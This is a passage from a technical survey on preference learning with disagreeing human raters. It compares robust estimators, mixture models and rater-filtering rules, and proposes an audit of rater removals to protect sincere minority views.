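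Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024) argue in *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics* that the two traditions treat outliers in opposite ways because they assume different things about good data. An analyst who assumes nothing can't distinguish a planted outlier from a rare but genuine observation, and has to guard against both. Removing outliers makes sense only if the analyst knows that good data seldom produce such points. For preference votes, the developer would need to know that sincere raters rarely choose B. A developer may know this about uncontested items, but contested items are by definition those where sincere raters often choose B.

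### Drop the very worst, then favor the next worst

A method that only upweights badly fitted votes will upweight slips too. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) trained a small network to predict whether people in a criminal justice dataset would reoffend. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which upweights high-loss examples, was less accurate than ordinary training, and its accuracy fluctuated. After they removed the roughly 1,000 highest-loss examples from the 5,049 in the training set, DRO became accurate and stable. Flipping 20% of the remaining labels made DRO perform badly again but barely affected ordinary training. The label-flipping result is stronger evidence that errors harm DRO, because nobody knows whether the removed examples were errors or unusual people.

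Their remedy, DORO, combines the two traditions. At each training step it

1. sorts the examples by loss,
2. ignores the worst share ε, and
3. trains on the worst-fitted share α of what is left.

On the 80–20 vote, with ε = 5%, DORO ignores five votes for B, leaving 80 for A and 15 for B. The worst-fitted 40% of these 95 votes is 38 votes, all 15 for B and 23 for A, so the fit gives A 23/38, or about 60%. The result depends heavily on what fraction of votes the developer drops.

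| Share dropped first | Votes for B that remain | Fitted share for A (α = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 50% |
| 5% | 15 | 61% |
| 10% | 10 | 72% |
| 13% | 7 | 80% |
| 15% | 5 | 85% |
| 20% | 0 | 100% |

If the developer drops more than about 13% of the votes, the minority ends up with less than its ordinary share, even though the second half of the method is meant to protect it. At 20%, the minority has no share left. All twenty votes for B have the same loss, so DORO's choice of which five to ignore at ε = 5% is arbitrary and doesn't single out the most careless ones.

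DORO can separate slips from dissent only where slips fit worse. In the earlier example of 1,000 votes, 16 dissenting votes were on uncontested items and were probably slips, and 40 were on contested items. Dropping 1.6% of the votes removes just the 16. If the developer then trains on the worst-fitted 10% of the rest, the contested items come out at about 59–41. Dropping 5.6% removes all 56, and the contested items come out at 100–0. The right ε, the fraction dropped, is therefore close to the rate of slips, which the developer can estimate from comparisons that have an obvious answer.

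Zhai and colleagues tested DORO on recognizing blond hair in 162,770 photographs of celebrities. They defined 16 overlapping groups and measured accuracy on the group where it was lowest. Ordinary training reached 53.9%, DRO 66.4% and DORO 72.2%. But DRO lowered average accuracy over all photographs to 82.8%, from 95.0% with ordinary training. On a dataset of online comments, worst-group accuracy was 64.6% for ordinary training, 63.9% for DRO and 68.0% for DORO, so DRO alone didn't help there.

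These results slightly overstate the method's performance, because the researchers chose each model, and the values of α and ε, with a validation set that recorded everybody's group. They found no satisfactory way to choose without those group labels. With α fixed at 0.2, the best ε for the photographs was only 0.5%, and increasing ε eventually lowered accuracy on the worst-served group. A developer who doesn't know the rater types can train with DORO but can't easily tell which settings protect each type.

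The theory behind DORO gives little comfort for small groups either. It limits the worst-served group's average loss to three times the quantity that DORO minimizes, or to

(3σ/α) × √(ε/(1 − ε))

if that is larger. Here α is the group's share, and σ is a limit on the loss's root mean square. But a group of that size can never have an average loss above σ/√α anyway. The bound therefore says something new only if ε is below about α/9. For a minority of 20%, that means about 2% contamination.

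### Recent work on both problems at once

Kim and colleagues extend the same two-step idea to models that predict how long patients will survive. Their simulation closely resembles the problem of minority raters. The training data is 90% majority, 8% minority and 2% outliers. The majority and minority react in the same way to one patient characteristic and in opposite ways to another, just as the two groups of raters agree on uncontested items and split on contested ones. The outliers react in the wrong direction to both characteristics, like raters who have mixed up the buttons.

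The score is the chance that a model correctly predicts which of two patients lives longer, so guessing scores 0.5. For the worse-served group, a standard model scored about 0.55. The new method was very unstable without trimming, but with 5% trimming it was stable and scored about 0.70. Trimming helped the minority here because the model fitted the outliers worse than it fitted the minority, and 5% was more than the share of outliers but less than the combined share of outliers and minority.

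The researchers used a real dataset of breast cancer patients and corrupted the survival times of 2% of the training patients. The worst-served group's score was 0.501 for a standard model, 0.562 for an outlier-resistant one, 0.574 for DRO and 0.613 for the new method. On a second dataset, the new method's gain over the standard model was only 0.013, much less than the variation between runs, and its predicted survival probabilities were less accurate. Unlike Zhai and colleagues, the researchers chose the settings without group labels, using the loss on the worst-fitted validation patients.

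Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025) warn in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* that CVaR-type methods may amplify outliers. They use a different kind of DRO, which guards against small movements of the data points rather than a reweighting of them. For linear models with suitable losses, including the logistic loss behind the Bradley–Terry model, they give an efficient algorithm that works even if an adversary chose the bad data. Its error grows with √ε, where ε is the contaminated fraction, so four times as much contamination doubles the error. The proof assumes a clean population and applies the shift to that population. If the developer has counted the twenty as contamination, the guarantee doesn't cover them.

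All the methods so far return one set of scores and differ only in where that set falls between the two camps. To keep both camps' answers, the developer needs a method that can return more than one set.

### List-decodable learning

List-decodable learning, which Charikar and colleagues use alongside trusted data, needs only a share α of the data to be good, even if that share is less than half, and assumes nothing about the rest. It returns a short list of candidate answers and guarantees that at least one is close to the truth.

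The list can be short because each candidate must account for a share α of the data. Candidates that lie far apart must account for mostly different data, so there can't be many of them. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Chen, Compton and colleagues, 2025) includes a proof sketch that implies at most 2/α well-separated candidates for data with a bell-shaped distribution, or ten when α = 0.2.

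To apply this to people, we can treat each rater as one data point made up of all their votes on a shared set of comparisons. With α = 0.2, the list must contain a pattern close to the majority's and one close to the minority's, since both groups are large enough.

The estimator needs more than one vote per rater to tell groups apart. If each rater has voted once, a group of twenty could be the twenty who chose B, twenty of those who chose A, or ten of each. Every split is consistent with the data, so the list would have to cover all of them. With more votes per rater, the groups become easier to separate. Charikar and colleagues show that an algorithm can sort points into groups if the groups' centers are further apart than about σ/√α, ignoring logarithmic factors, where σ measures the spread within a group. This holds even if an adversary adds points.

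In the hypothetical pool from earlier, where raters vote with their own group 95% of the time, coding the votes as +1 and −1 gives a spread of 0.44 and a threshold of about 0.97. The distance between the two groups is 1.8 times the square root of the number of contested items that everyone answered, so it is 1.8 for one item and 5.7 for ten. Both distances exceed the threshold, but the theorem leaves out constants, so the wider margin is safer.

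Charikar and colleagues also describe a simple method, which a developer can adapt, for turning a few trusted answers into a list. The developer picks three raters at random, assumes that they belong to the same group, and works out the pattern they share. Many triples will be mixed, but if twenty of a hundred raters are in the minority, about one triple in 140 contains only minority raters, so a little over 400 random triples have a 95% chance of including one. The developer then keeps the patterns that at least twenty raters follow.

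The guarantees are weaker than they sound. Short lists are inaccurate, and the error grows as the good share shrinks. Chen and colleagues prove that a list whose best candidate is within a distance t of the truth needs a length of about

e^(C × ln²(1/α)/t²)

where t is in standard deviations and C is an unspecified constant. If C were 1 and α were 0.2, an error of one standard deviation would take 13 candidates, and an error of half a standard deviation about 32,000. The efficient algorithm also needs an amount of data that grows as a high power of the number of comparisons. List decoding is therefore more useful to developers as a way of thinking about groups than as software.

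The method considers only whether a group is large and coherent enough, so a coordinated 20% of raters can get on the list as easily as a sincere 20%. If 20 of 100 raters are sincere, the other 80 could, in the worst case, contain four fake groups of 20. The method guarantees that a sincere group of the promised size appears on the list, but not that the other entries are sincere.

When raters belong to different groups, several candidate answers may deserve to stay, so the developer should use verified group members to check each one rather than to pick only one.

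### Fitting a mixture of rater types

The practical counterpart is a mixture model, which assumes that the pool contains a small number of rater types with one reward model each. Mueller and Veinott's method, described earlier, puts each person in exactly one group. The probabilistic version, which statisticians fit with a procedure called expectation–maximization, allows for doubt:

1. Choose a number of types. Give each type a share of the pool and a rough reward model of its own.
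2. For each rater, compute the probability of belonging to each type, based on how well that type's scores predict all of the rater's votes.
3. Refit each type's reward model, weighting each rater's votes by the probability that the rater belongs to it. Update the shares.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.

Once the procedure has found the two types in the hypothetical pool, a rater whose only vote on the contested items was for B has an 83% probability of belonging to the minority type. After two such votes and no others, the probability is 99%. The fit then has two answers on the contested items, about 95–5 for A among four fifths of the raters and about 95–5 for B among the rest.

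This changes which votes look like outliers. A vote for B no longer contradicts the model, because the model includes a type of rater that prefers B. A minority rater's vote for A on a contested item now fits badly and is probably a slip. If the developer still wants to trim, doing so within each type is much safer than trimming the whole pool.

A mixture needs several comparisons from each rater. With two types of rater and r separate comparisons, there are 2r + 1 unknowns, which are each type's preference share on each comparison and the relative size of the types. The raters' patterns of votes supply 2^r − 1 independent facts. One comparison supplies one fact for three unknowns, so an 80–20 tally alone can't determine the mixture. Two comparisons supply three facts for five unknowns, and three supply seven for seven, so two types need at least three comparisons. More types need more comparisons,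 and noisy votes need many more than the minimum.

Two comparisons per rater can still rule out the possibility that all raters have the same preferences. If each rater in the hypothetical pool answers two contested items, about 18 in 100 will choose the minority's answer both times, compared with about 5 in 100 if they all had the same preferences and made mistakes independently.

The procedure will also find types that don't exist. In world 1, every rater picks A four times in five. If a hundred of these raters each judge five comparisons, about 26 will choose B at least twice by luck. If the developer asks for two types, the program can group these 26 as one type. They chose B 45% of the time and the others 11%, which looks like a real difference. On five new comparisons, both groups would choose B about 20% of the time.

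As before, testing on comparisons that weren't used to form the groups guards against lucky groupings. The types should predict those votes better than a single reward model does. Rerunning the procedure from several random starts also helps, because a type that appears in only one run is probably an accident. Adding another type will nearly always improve the fit to the votes used to form the types, so that improvement isn't evidence that the extra type is real.

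Careless raters also need their own type, or they end up spread over the real types and make them less distinct. The developer can add a type with no reward model, whose members choose each output half the time. A random clicker with a few dozen votes will be assigned to this type, while a minority rater won't.

A mixture shares some weaknesses with list decoding. It can fit a campaign as a type of rater, just as it would a real minority. A type with 3% of the raters also has only 3% of the votes to train on, so its reward model will be poor even if the program recognizes the type. A developer who already has reliable group labels can skip the search for types and use NUTMEG.

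### Honest outliers in federated learning

Nobody has measured exactly what a robust estimator does to a sincere minority of raters, because real preference data don't record who is sincere. Researchers can measure a parallel effect in federated learning, where phones, hospitals or other participants train a shared model on their own data and send only the proposed changes to a central server. Some participants may be faulty or malicious, so the server may replace the average of the proposals with a robust summary. Participants with unusual data send unusual proposals.

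In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) trained a model to recognize handwritten digits with twenty participants and no attackers. Some digits were much rarer than others.

| How the server combined the proposals | Accuracy, similar data | Accuracy, differing data |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 98.79% | 98.75% |
| Krum (the proposal closest to its neighbors) | 97.95% | 89.90% |
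| Median of each number in the proposals | 97.72% | 80.36% |
| Geometric median | 98.62% | 82.60% |
| Centered clipping (a cap on each proposal's influence) | 98.78% | 98.78% |

When the participants' data differed, the three rules that favor typical proposals lost between 8 and 17 points, even with no attackers. Karimireddy and colleagues report that the models trained with these rules had learned only the two or three most common digits. A simplified example shows why. If about half the participants propose +1 and the others −1, the average is close to zero, but each of these rules returns +1 or −1.

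With five attackers among 25 participants, robust rules can do even worse. In the "mimic" attack, the five copy one honest participant, so no filter can recognize them. Krum's accuracy fell to 37%, while averaging still reached 93%. The attackers are the federated-learning equivalent of campaigners who imitate a real community.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Data via Gradient Splitting*, found that excluding every attacker isn't enough if honest participants are excluded too. In their tests with 20% attackers, some strict rules kept out all the attackers, but accuracy still fell when the participants' data differed. The rules had also excluded honest proposals, and the average of the remaining ones was far from the average of all the honest ones.

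One repair is bucketing, in which the server shuffles the proposals into small random groups, averages each group and applies the robust rule to the averages. On the 80–20 vote, the median of a hundred single votes is A, which gives a fit of 100–0. With twenty random buckets of five raters each, the median bucket typically contains four votes for A and one for B, which restores 80–20. But bucketing also spreads bad participants across the buckets. If the twenty B voters are campaigners, about two thirds of the buckets contain at least one of them.

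Centered clipping limits how far any one proposal can pull the result without discarding it, much as R3M caps the pull of a vote. It did well in both of these experiments. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, show that it gives biased results when attackers send very large proposals, and that the bias grows as honest participants differ more. Their alternative gives no weight to proposals beyond a cut-off. That argument for a hard cut-off carries over poorly to preference votes, because a malicious participant can send an enormous number as a proposal, but a single vote in an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit never pulls with a strength above 1.

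Another repair is to add a second measurement. Wu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *FedPCA*, point out that participants with rare data and participants with wrong labels both have a high loss, so weighting by loss alone either boosts the mislabeled participants or suppresses the rare ones. They therefore also measure how cleanly the model separates the classes in each participant's data, which requires no labels. High loss with poor separation suggests rare data, while high loss with clean separation suggests wrong labels. A mixture model then sorts the participants into common, rare and mislabeled.

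The earlier check on uncontested items can serve as the second measurement for raters, since it doesn't depend on how they vote on contested ones.

Wrongly excluding participants also harms them. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) lists damage to their reputation, exclusion from future tasks and lost payments, and says developers should weigh these against the harm an undetected attacker could do. Paid raters face the same harms.

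### Matching the estimator to the evidence

No estimator is best for every pool, because each requires the developer to know something in advance. The table therefore starts with the evidence the developer has. It applies after the developer has removed any raters whom outside evidence shows to be careless or insincere.

| Evidence that the developer has | Estimator | What it protects | What it gives up |
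|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled votes without rater identifiers | Ordinary Bradley–Terry fit | The minority's share of the score gap | Any defense against slips and campaigns |
| A question with one right answer, and a measured rate of slips | Trimming or a robust loss, with ε near that rate | The right answer against scattered errors | Any sincere group that fits as badly as the errors |
| Careful raters, but users who may differ from them | DRO | The worst-served group of at least α | Accuracy for everyone else, and resistance to slips |
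| A slip rate far below the size of the smallest group that matters | DORO or its successors | Groups much larger than ε | Groups close to ε in size, and easy tuning |
| Rater identifiers, at least three and preferably dozens of comparisons each, and votes held back for testing | Mixture of rater types | A separate answer for each type | Types too small to train on, and protection from campaigns |
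| Reliable group labels and enough votes from every group | NUTMEG | Each declared group's own answer | Dissenters within a declared group |
| A pool in which the reliable raters may be a minority, and a few verified members of each group | List-decodable learning | A place on the list for every group of at least α | Precision, a single answer, and practical amounts of data |

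## Set the removal threshold and audit who was removed

Developers choose an estimator on the assumption that they have already removed the careless and insincere raters. Many developers do this by scoring each rater on their labels alone and dropping the lowest scorers. They have to decide how many to drop and check afterwards whether they dropped the right people.

### Four filters tested on known spammers

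Evidence about thresholds is scarce because research teams seldom keep the answers of raters they exclude. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, considered 22 datasets and found only two with usable answers from known spammers. In DICES-350, 123 people rated the same 350 items for harmful language on a three-point scale, and the dataset's creators had labeled 19 of them (15%) as spammers. In a survey of workers on the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk, 207 people answered 16 questions on a seven-point scale, and 40 of them (19%) were labeled as spammers.

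Fleisig and colleagues ranked the raters by four different scores and removed more and more of the lowest scorers:

- MACE's competence score estimates how often a rater gives a real answer instead of spam.
- CrowdTruth's worker quality score multiplies a rater's agreement with the other raters by their agreement with the combined answer. Disagreement on ambiguous items counts less.
- Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters, corrected for chance. Each rater's score is their average kappa with everyone else.
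- Random scores serve as a baseline.

The researchers measured how many raters each filter correctly classified as spammers or genuine. They also measured how varied the remaining labels were, using the standard deviation and the entropy, which is low when nearly everyone gives the same answer. They compared the remaining labels with the genuine raters' labels using the mean absolute error (the average gap between the two sets' mean labels on each item) and a measure of how far the full distributions differ.

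Detection was best when the filters removed only 2–4% of raters. On DICES, kappa and MACE did better than removing nobody as long as they removed fewer than 10% of raters, while CrowdTruth quickly did worse. On the Mechanical Turk survey, no filter did better than removing nobody at any threshold.

Removing nobody is a strong baseline because it classifies 104 of the 123 DICES raters correctly. A filter is more accurate only if more than half of the raters it removes are spammers. On the survey, at least half of the raters that each filter removed were genuine at every threshold, so no filter was more accurate than removing nobody.

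The mean absolute error on the survey changed little until the filters had removed about 5% of raters, then grew. On DICES, CrowdTruth increased the error much faster than the other filters. All three filters generally lowered the entropy, CrowdTruth most of all, so the remaining raters looked more unanimous than the full pool.

The 2–4% thresholds amount to only three to five DICES raters. Every rater answered every question, which is rare in preference data, and the answers were ratings and survey responses, not pairwise comparisons. The spam labels came from the original quality checks of attention, timing and labeling behavior, so a genuine rater who failed those checks counts here as a spammer. The results are a good reason to distrust large removals, but they don't show that 4% is the right threshold for another dataset.

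### Why agreement is a poor sign of spam

Most spammers in both datasets gave answers that looked like those of genuine raters. The few who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time, so their answers had unusually low entropy. Agreement filters work best against people who click at random.

Suppose that raters in the hypothetical pool, where half of the items are contested, label outputs as safe or unsafe, and that the majority answers "safe" on 70% of all items. Someone who always clicks "safe" matches the majority on 70% of items, while a careful minority rater matches it on only 50%, so an agreement filter removes the minority rater first.

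Fleisig and colleagues tested this explanation with artificial spammers. When the spammers clicked at random, MACE, CrowdTruth and kappa all beat the baseline. When the spammers always gave the most common answer, MACE classified every DICES rater correctly, because it estimates each rater's habitual answer as well as their competence. CrowdTruth and kappa failed, and all three methods failed on the survey. Most survey questions had the same most common answer, so MACE scored constant answers as accurate.

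Randomizing the sides in pairwise comparisons removes this advantage for a rater who always clicks left. But a rater who always picks the longer output could still score well if most raters tend to prefer longer outputs.

Developers can check for raters who habitually choose the same answer. *SessionIntentBench* (2025), a benchmark of online shopping behavior, excluded workers who overwhelmingly favored one option, including one who chose the same option in 5,540 of 7,644 answers. This check doesn't penalize disagreement, but it can catch sincere raters whose views usually lead to the same answer. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), which collected harm ratings for AI-generated images, flagged anyone who chose "not harmful" more than 35 times. It also flagged raters who worked unusually fast, wrote few comments or contradicted themselves. The researchers then inspected the raters' work by hand,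 so someone who sincerely found most images harmless had a chance to stay.

### Removing as many raters as the estimated spam rate

A common rule is to estimate the share of spammers and remove that share of raters, starting with the lowest scorers. In the experiments, this worked only for artificial spammers. Accuracy peaked at that share when the spammers clicked at random, and MACE also identified exactly the spammers among the DICES raters when they always gave the most common answer.

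It failed with the real spammers. Removing 19 of the 123 DICES raters did no better than removing nobody, so at least ten of the 19 were genuine raters and at least ten spammers remained. On the survey, at most 20 of the 40 raters removed were spammers.

A hypothetical example shows how this can change a vote. Suppose that 15 of 100 raters click at random, and the 85 sincere raters prefer A to B by 68 to 17, or 80%. With everyone included, A gets 75.5%. The developer then filters out seven clickers and eight of the 17 sincere dissenters, which is close to the best result that the DICES data allow. A now gets 72 of the remaining 85 votes, or 84.7%. The error is about as large as before, but it now understates the minority's share instead of overstating it.

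A better rule is to remove every rater who fails a standard that doesn't depend on dissent, however many that is. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a framework for documenting crowdsourced data, describes a project in which raters judged tweets in batches of 40 questions. Each batch included five checks: an attention question, two repeated questions, and two tweets on which the researchers expected no disagreement. The researchers dropped any batch with two or more wrong answers, which removed 12% of the data. Dropping a batch was also a milder penalty for a rater than exclusion from the whole project.

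The repeated questions should be uncontested, as in any test of a single rater. A careful rater who makes mistakes on 5% of the checks fails about 2% of batches, but about 17% if both repeats are close comparisons like the one in world 1.

The developer should count the votes lost as well as the raters removed. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that 28 of the 115 annotators in HH produced most of its annotations. Those 28 must have averaged at least 1.8% each, so dropping three of them could remove more than 5% of the data.

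### Majority votes and quality filters

Taking a majority vote can erase minority judgments without excluding any rater. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) studies HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts. Three crowdworkers labeled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. Of the 950 disputed posts in the test set, 405 (42.6%) were split between hate speech and offensive, with nobody choosing normal. That is more than the 33% expected if disagreement were spread evenly over the three possible pairs of labels, although most of the disputed posts were split in other ways.

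The researchers trained one classifier on the majority labels, one on the share of votes for each label, and one with a separate output for each of 106 annotators. All three matched the majority label on at least 80% of the unanimous posts but only 55–58% of the disputed ones. Some of this drop is unavoidable because the majority label on a disputed post is a two-to-one vote, so a randomly chosen one of its three annotators would match it only two-thirds of the time. A model that had learned the minority's view would also score poorly on these posts, since the minority's label is counted as wrong.

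When the classifier trained on majority labels was wrong about a post on the boundary, it gave its answer an average probability of 71%, compared with 50% for the classifier with separate outputs. Training on majority labels had hidden people's disagreement about these posts.

Muhumuza and colleagues also checked whether the disagreements were mistakes. HateXplain's annotators had highlighted the words that justified their labels. Among pairs of annotators who gave different labels to a boundary post, 73.1% had substantially overlapping highlights, and the average overlap was about the same as for pairs who agreed. Careless reading doesn't easily explain this, but the highlights would also overlap if a rater read carefully and then hesitated or clicked the wrong label.

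The researchers concede that with three annotators per post, they cannot tell whether a dissenting annotator has a different threshold for hate or made a mistake, such as misreading the post. If every annotator held the same view but picked a wrong label one time in five, the three would still disagree on about 49% of posts. The study shows where majority voting discards judgments, but not how many of those judgments the annotators would repeat if asked again.

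Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*, interviewed 30 people who build datasets. One said that majority voting can "squash or stifle diverse opinions" on subjective tasks, and another described quality filters that removed African-American and Hispanic-American vernacular from text. The interviews also suggest that reviewers may still demand agreement scores for datasets on subjective tasks and treat low agreement as a sign of poor quality. Munir and colleagues point out that the easiest way to raise these scores is to remove the raters or labels that diverge. They also cite a finding that 42% of experiments drop categories with few members during data preparation, which excludes minorities before any analysis.

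### What developers disclose

The companies behind the best-known models publish little about which raters they exclude. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed the public documents for OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, up to August 2025. Most of the detail comes from papers published in 2022 and 2023.

| Model family | What the documents disclose | What they leave out |
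|---|---|---|
| GPT | Screening for InstructGPT by agreement with the researchers | Hiring, screening and filtering from GPT-4 on |
| Claude | No filtering by agreement in 2022, but removal of the weakest preferences; later, that outside platforms manage the workers | Screening and filtering in later models |
| Llama | For Llama 2, tests of raters' fit with Meta's quality criteria and guidelines on sensitive topics, possibly only for people who wrote example answers | Screening of raters in later models |
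| Gemini, Gemma, Qwen | That people compared or ranked outputs | Screening of raters and filtering of preference data |

According to Chalkidis, the 2025 documents for Claude 4 and GPT-5 do not explain how the companies use human-collected data, or whether they still use it. Possible reasons include commercial secrecy, a shift of attention to new capabilities, and greater use of AI-generated feedback. Outsiders can't learn how many raters a company removed, under what rule, or how those raters voted, though the missing information doesn't prove that these companies drop dissenters.

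Developers who release their preference data disclose more, and they report filtering by agreement. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons from Nvidia. Three to five people judged each pair of outputs on a scale from "much better" for one to "much better" for the other. The researchers kept the three judgments that agreed most. If even these were more than two points apart, they dropped the comparison because they considered it too subjective or thought raters had missed something important. They report a weighted kappa of 0.89 and attribute it partly to this filtering.

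This rule strongly favors the majority in the 80–20 vote. Suppose each rater calls their preferred output "better", the middle strength on the scale. With five raters, at least three must prefer the same output, so the three who agree most always agree perfectly. They choose A about 94% of the time, so the minority's share falls from 20% to 6%. With three raters, the rule drops 48% of such comparisons, and A wins 98% of those that remain. The high kappa is therefore partly a product of the rule and is a poor measure of how much the original raters agreed.

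The earlier *HelpSteer2* (2024) acknowledges that raters can differ because of individual preferences as well as misunderstandings. Its vendor still removed annotations from people whose agreement with others was consistently low, and all stages of filtering together excluded about half of the annotations. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a benchmark for reward models that covers several media, removed 15% of its samples because the annotators could not reach a consensus.

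Some projects screen raters before they start. *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, had annotators rate and rank 100 examples with reference answers. *MENLO* (2025), which measures how native-like a model's answers sound in 47 languages, required 80% accuracy against its researchers' answers and retrained people who scored lower. Retraining is gentler than exclusion. The test makes sense when raters apply a guideline, but less so when they judge local tone, because a native speaker may know better than the researchers and the test examples were in English.

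A published count of exclusions may not show whether minority preferences were removed. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* excluded 151 of its 972 main judgments, or 16%, because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or "other abnormal annotator behaviors". That passage doesn't define the last category, so readers can't tell whether it includes unusual preferences.

Academic research has the same gap. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology. The papers reported a recruitment method for 90.4% of tasks but information on annotator training for only 18.7%. Studies that used people to evaluate models were less likely to report quality control than studies that built datasets. The researchers caution that studies may have taken steps they didn't report.

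### An audit procedure

An audit should be able to show that a removal was wrong while the developer can still reverse it. It has five steps:

1. Keep every raw label, and mark removed raters instead of deleting them. Record the rule that each one failed and who applied it.
2. Compare the distribution of labels before and after removal, separately for contested and uncontested items.
3. Compare removal rates by demographic group and by rater type.
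4. Invite back a random sample of the removed raters and question them again.
5. Refit the model with and without the removed raters.

In the second step, a change only on contested items is a warning sign. If a contested comparison moves from 80–20 to 90–10 while agreement on uncontested items stays at 98%, the filter has mainly removed dissenting raters, because removing careless ones should have raised agreement on the uncontested items too. A filter can shift the labels even if it ignores what people prefer, as consistency filtering did with the harm ratings in PluriHarms.

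For the third step, suppose a project has 1,000 raters, 200 of them from one group, and a filter removes 50 raters, 25 of them from that group.

| | Removed | Kept | Total | Removal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group | 25 | 175 | 200 | 12.5% |
| Everyone else | 25 | 775 | 800 | 3.1% |

If the filter ignored group membership and anything related to it, about 10 of the 50 would come from the group. Fisher's exact test, which counts all the ways to draw 50 people from the 1,000, puts the chance of drawing 25 or more from the group at about one in a million, so luck is not a plausible explanation. Even 16 would have been suspicious, since a count at least that high occurs by chance only 2.7% of the time. Yet the group's share of the pool falls only from 20% to 18.4%, so the developer would see little wrong in the final pool.

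The test shows only that the difference needs an explanation, not that the 25 were sincere. The group may contain more careless raters, perhaps because the developer recruited many of its members through a site that attracts them. The checks may also have been harder for people working in a second language.

It is also unreliable for small groups. If the filter removed three members of a group of 20, their removal rate of 15% would be three times the overall rate, but chance alone would remove three or more about 7% of the time. Testing many groups makes false alarms likely. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, a fair filter has a 64% chance of failing at least one. Dividing the 5% by the number of tests corrects for this, and the result for the group of 200 would still be clearly significant.

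Counting removals by rater type can reveal losses that counting by demographic group misses. Suppose 40 of the group's 200 members share a minority preference, and the filter removed 25 of them and no one else in the group. The group has lost 12.5% of its members, but the rater type has lost 62.5%. The developer has to identify the types from the raw data, because a type may be too small to find after the filter has removed most of its raters.

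The fourth step tests whether the removed raters were careless. The developer could invite back ten of the 25 raters removed from the group and ten of the other 25, pay them, and give each one ten uncontested comparisons with a pass mark of eight. As before, nearly all careful raters pass this test and few random clickers do. If eight of the ten group members pass, the best estimate is that 80% of the group's removed raters were careful. With so few people, the true figure could be from about 44% to 97%, but even 44% would mean that the filter made many mistakes. The developer should then retest all 25 of the group's removed raters and reinstate those who pass. People who don't reply should be counted separately, because careless raters may be less likely to come back.

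Two studies show how to carry out the fifth step. In *VEATIC* (2023), a dataset of emotions in videos, one rater's answers had a correlation below 0.2 with the consensus of the others. Removing this rater barely changed the consensus (the versions with and without them correlated at 0.999), so the researchers kept the rater to avoid losing an alternative reading of the videos. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a study of automated judges, excluded one annotator and reported that restoring that person's 14 reviews would move its main measure from 72.4% to 72.3%. A separate team had excluded the annotator on grounds that did not involve the two metrics under comparison, though the permitted grounds included low agreement with other annotators.

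When a refit barely changes the result, the removal gained little, and keeping the raters is the safer choice. But a small average change can hide a large change for a minority. If only the 40 raters with the minority preference choose B on a contested comparison, the removal cuts B's share from 4% to 1.6%, which is only 2.4 percentage points but 60% of B's support. The developer should therefore compare the two fits on contested items and for each rater type. A refit is also better for judging a set of removals than for judging a single rater, since *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes the final model's performance as a delayed and noisy measure of any one annotator's effort.

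## Decide what the trained model does with the remaining disagreement

Even if the audit finds nothing wrong and all twenty votes for B stay in the data, the trained model may almost never recommend B. Training magnifies the majority's lead when the penalty for moving away from the starting model is weak. With no penalty, the model always produces A. Even a bare majority, such as 51–49, is enough for this, as Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*. *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, a University of Washington thesis, finds that current instruction tuning also makes models worse at adopting different people's judgments and at giving varied answers to questions with many valid ones.

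The developer therefore has to decide what the model should do when people disagree. Unless a source is named, the calculations below are original.

### Votes and strength of preference

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a Bradley–Terry model fit to pooled votes ranks outputs by Borda count, which is the average share of votes an output wins against the other outputs. With only two outputs, this is the ordinary vote share.

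This rule ignores how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of an assistant for college applicants, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Suppose answer A leaves the grant out and answer B mentions it. Eighty students prefer A by 1 point, and twenty, who need the money, prefer B by 6 points. A wins the vote 80 to 20, but the average benefit across all hundred students is 0.8 points for A and 1.2 for B, so a developer who maximizes average reward would choose B.

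Votes don't show how strongly raters prefer a response. If 80 raters prefer A by 1 point and 20 prefer B, the vote is 80 to 20 however strongly the twenty prefer B. If they prefer it by 1 point, the average favors A by 0.8 to 0.2, but if they prefer it by more than 4 points, the average favors B. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average reward from anonymous votes, even with unlimited data.

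The result of pooling votes also depends on which outputs the developer compares. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) describes two equally large groups that judge three outputs. One group gives them 6, 1 and 4 points, and the other gives them 3, 9 and 4. The second output has the highest average. But if the third output's share of the comparison set rises from 2% to 4%, the output DPO ranks highest changes from the second to the first, even though both groups' scores stay the same. Shirali and colleagues also estimated scores for the answer options in 1,519 Pew survey questions. On 306 of them, a different mix of comparisons would change the ranking of the options, and on 136 it would change the top one.

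Pooling can also promote a compromise that few people want. In another of their examples, one third of users strongly prefer long summaries, one third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries tie for the highest average reward, but DPO ranks medium ones first.

### What a single model should maximize

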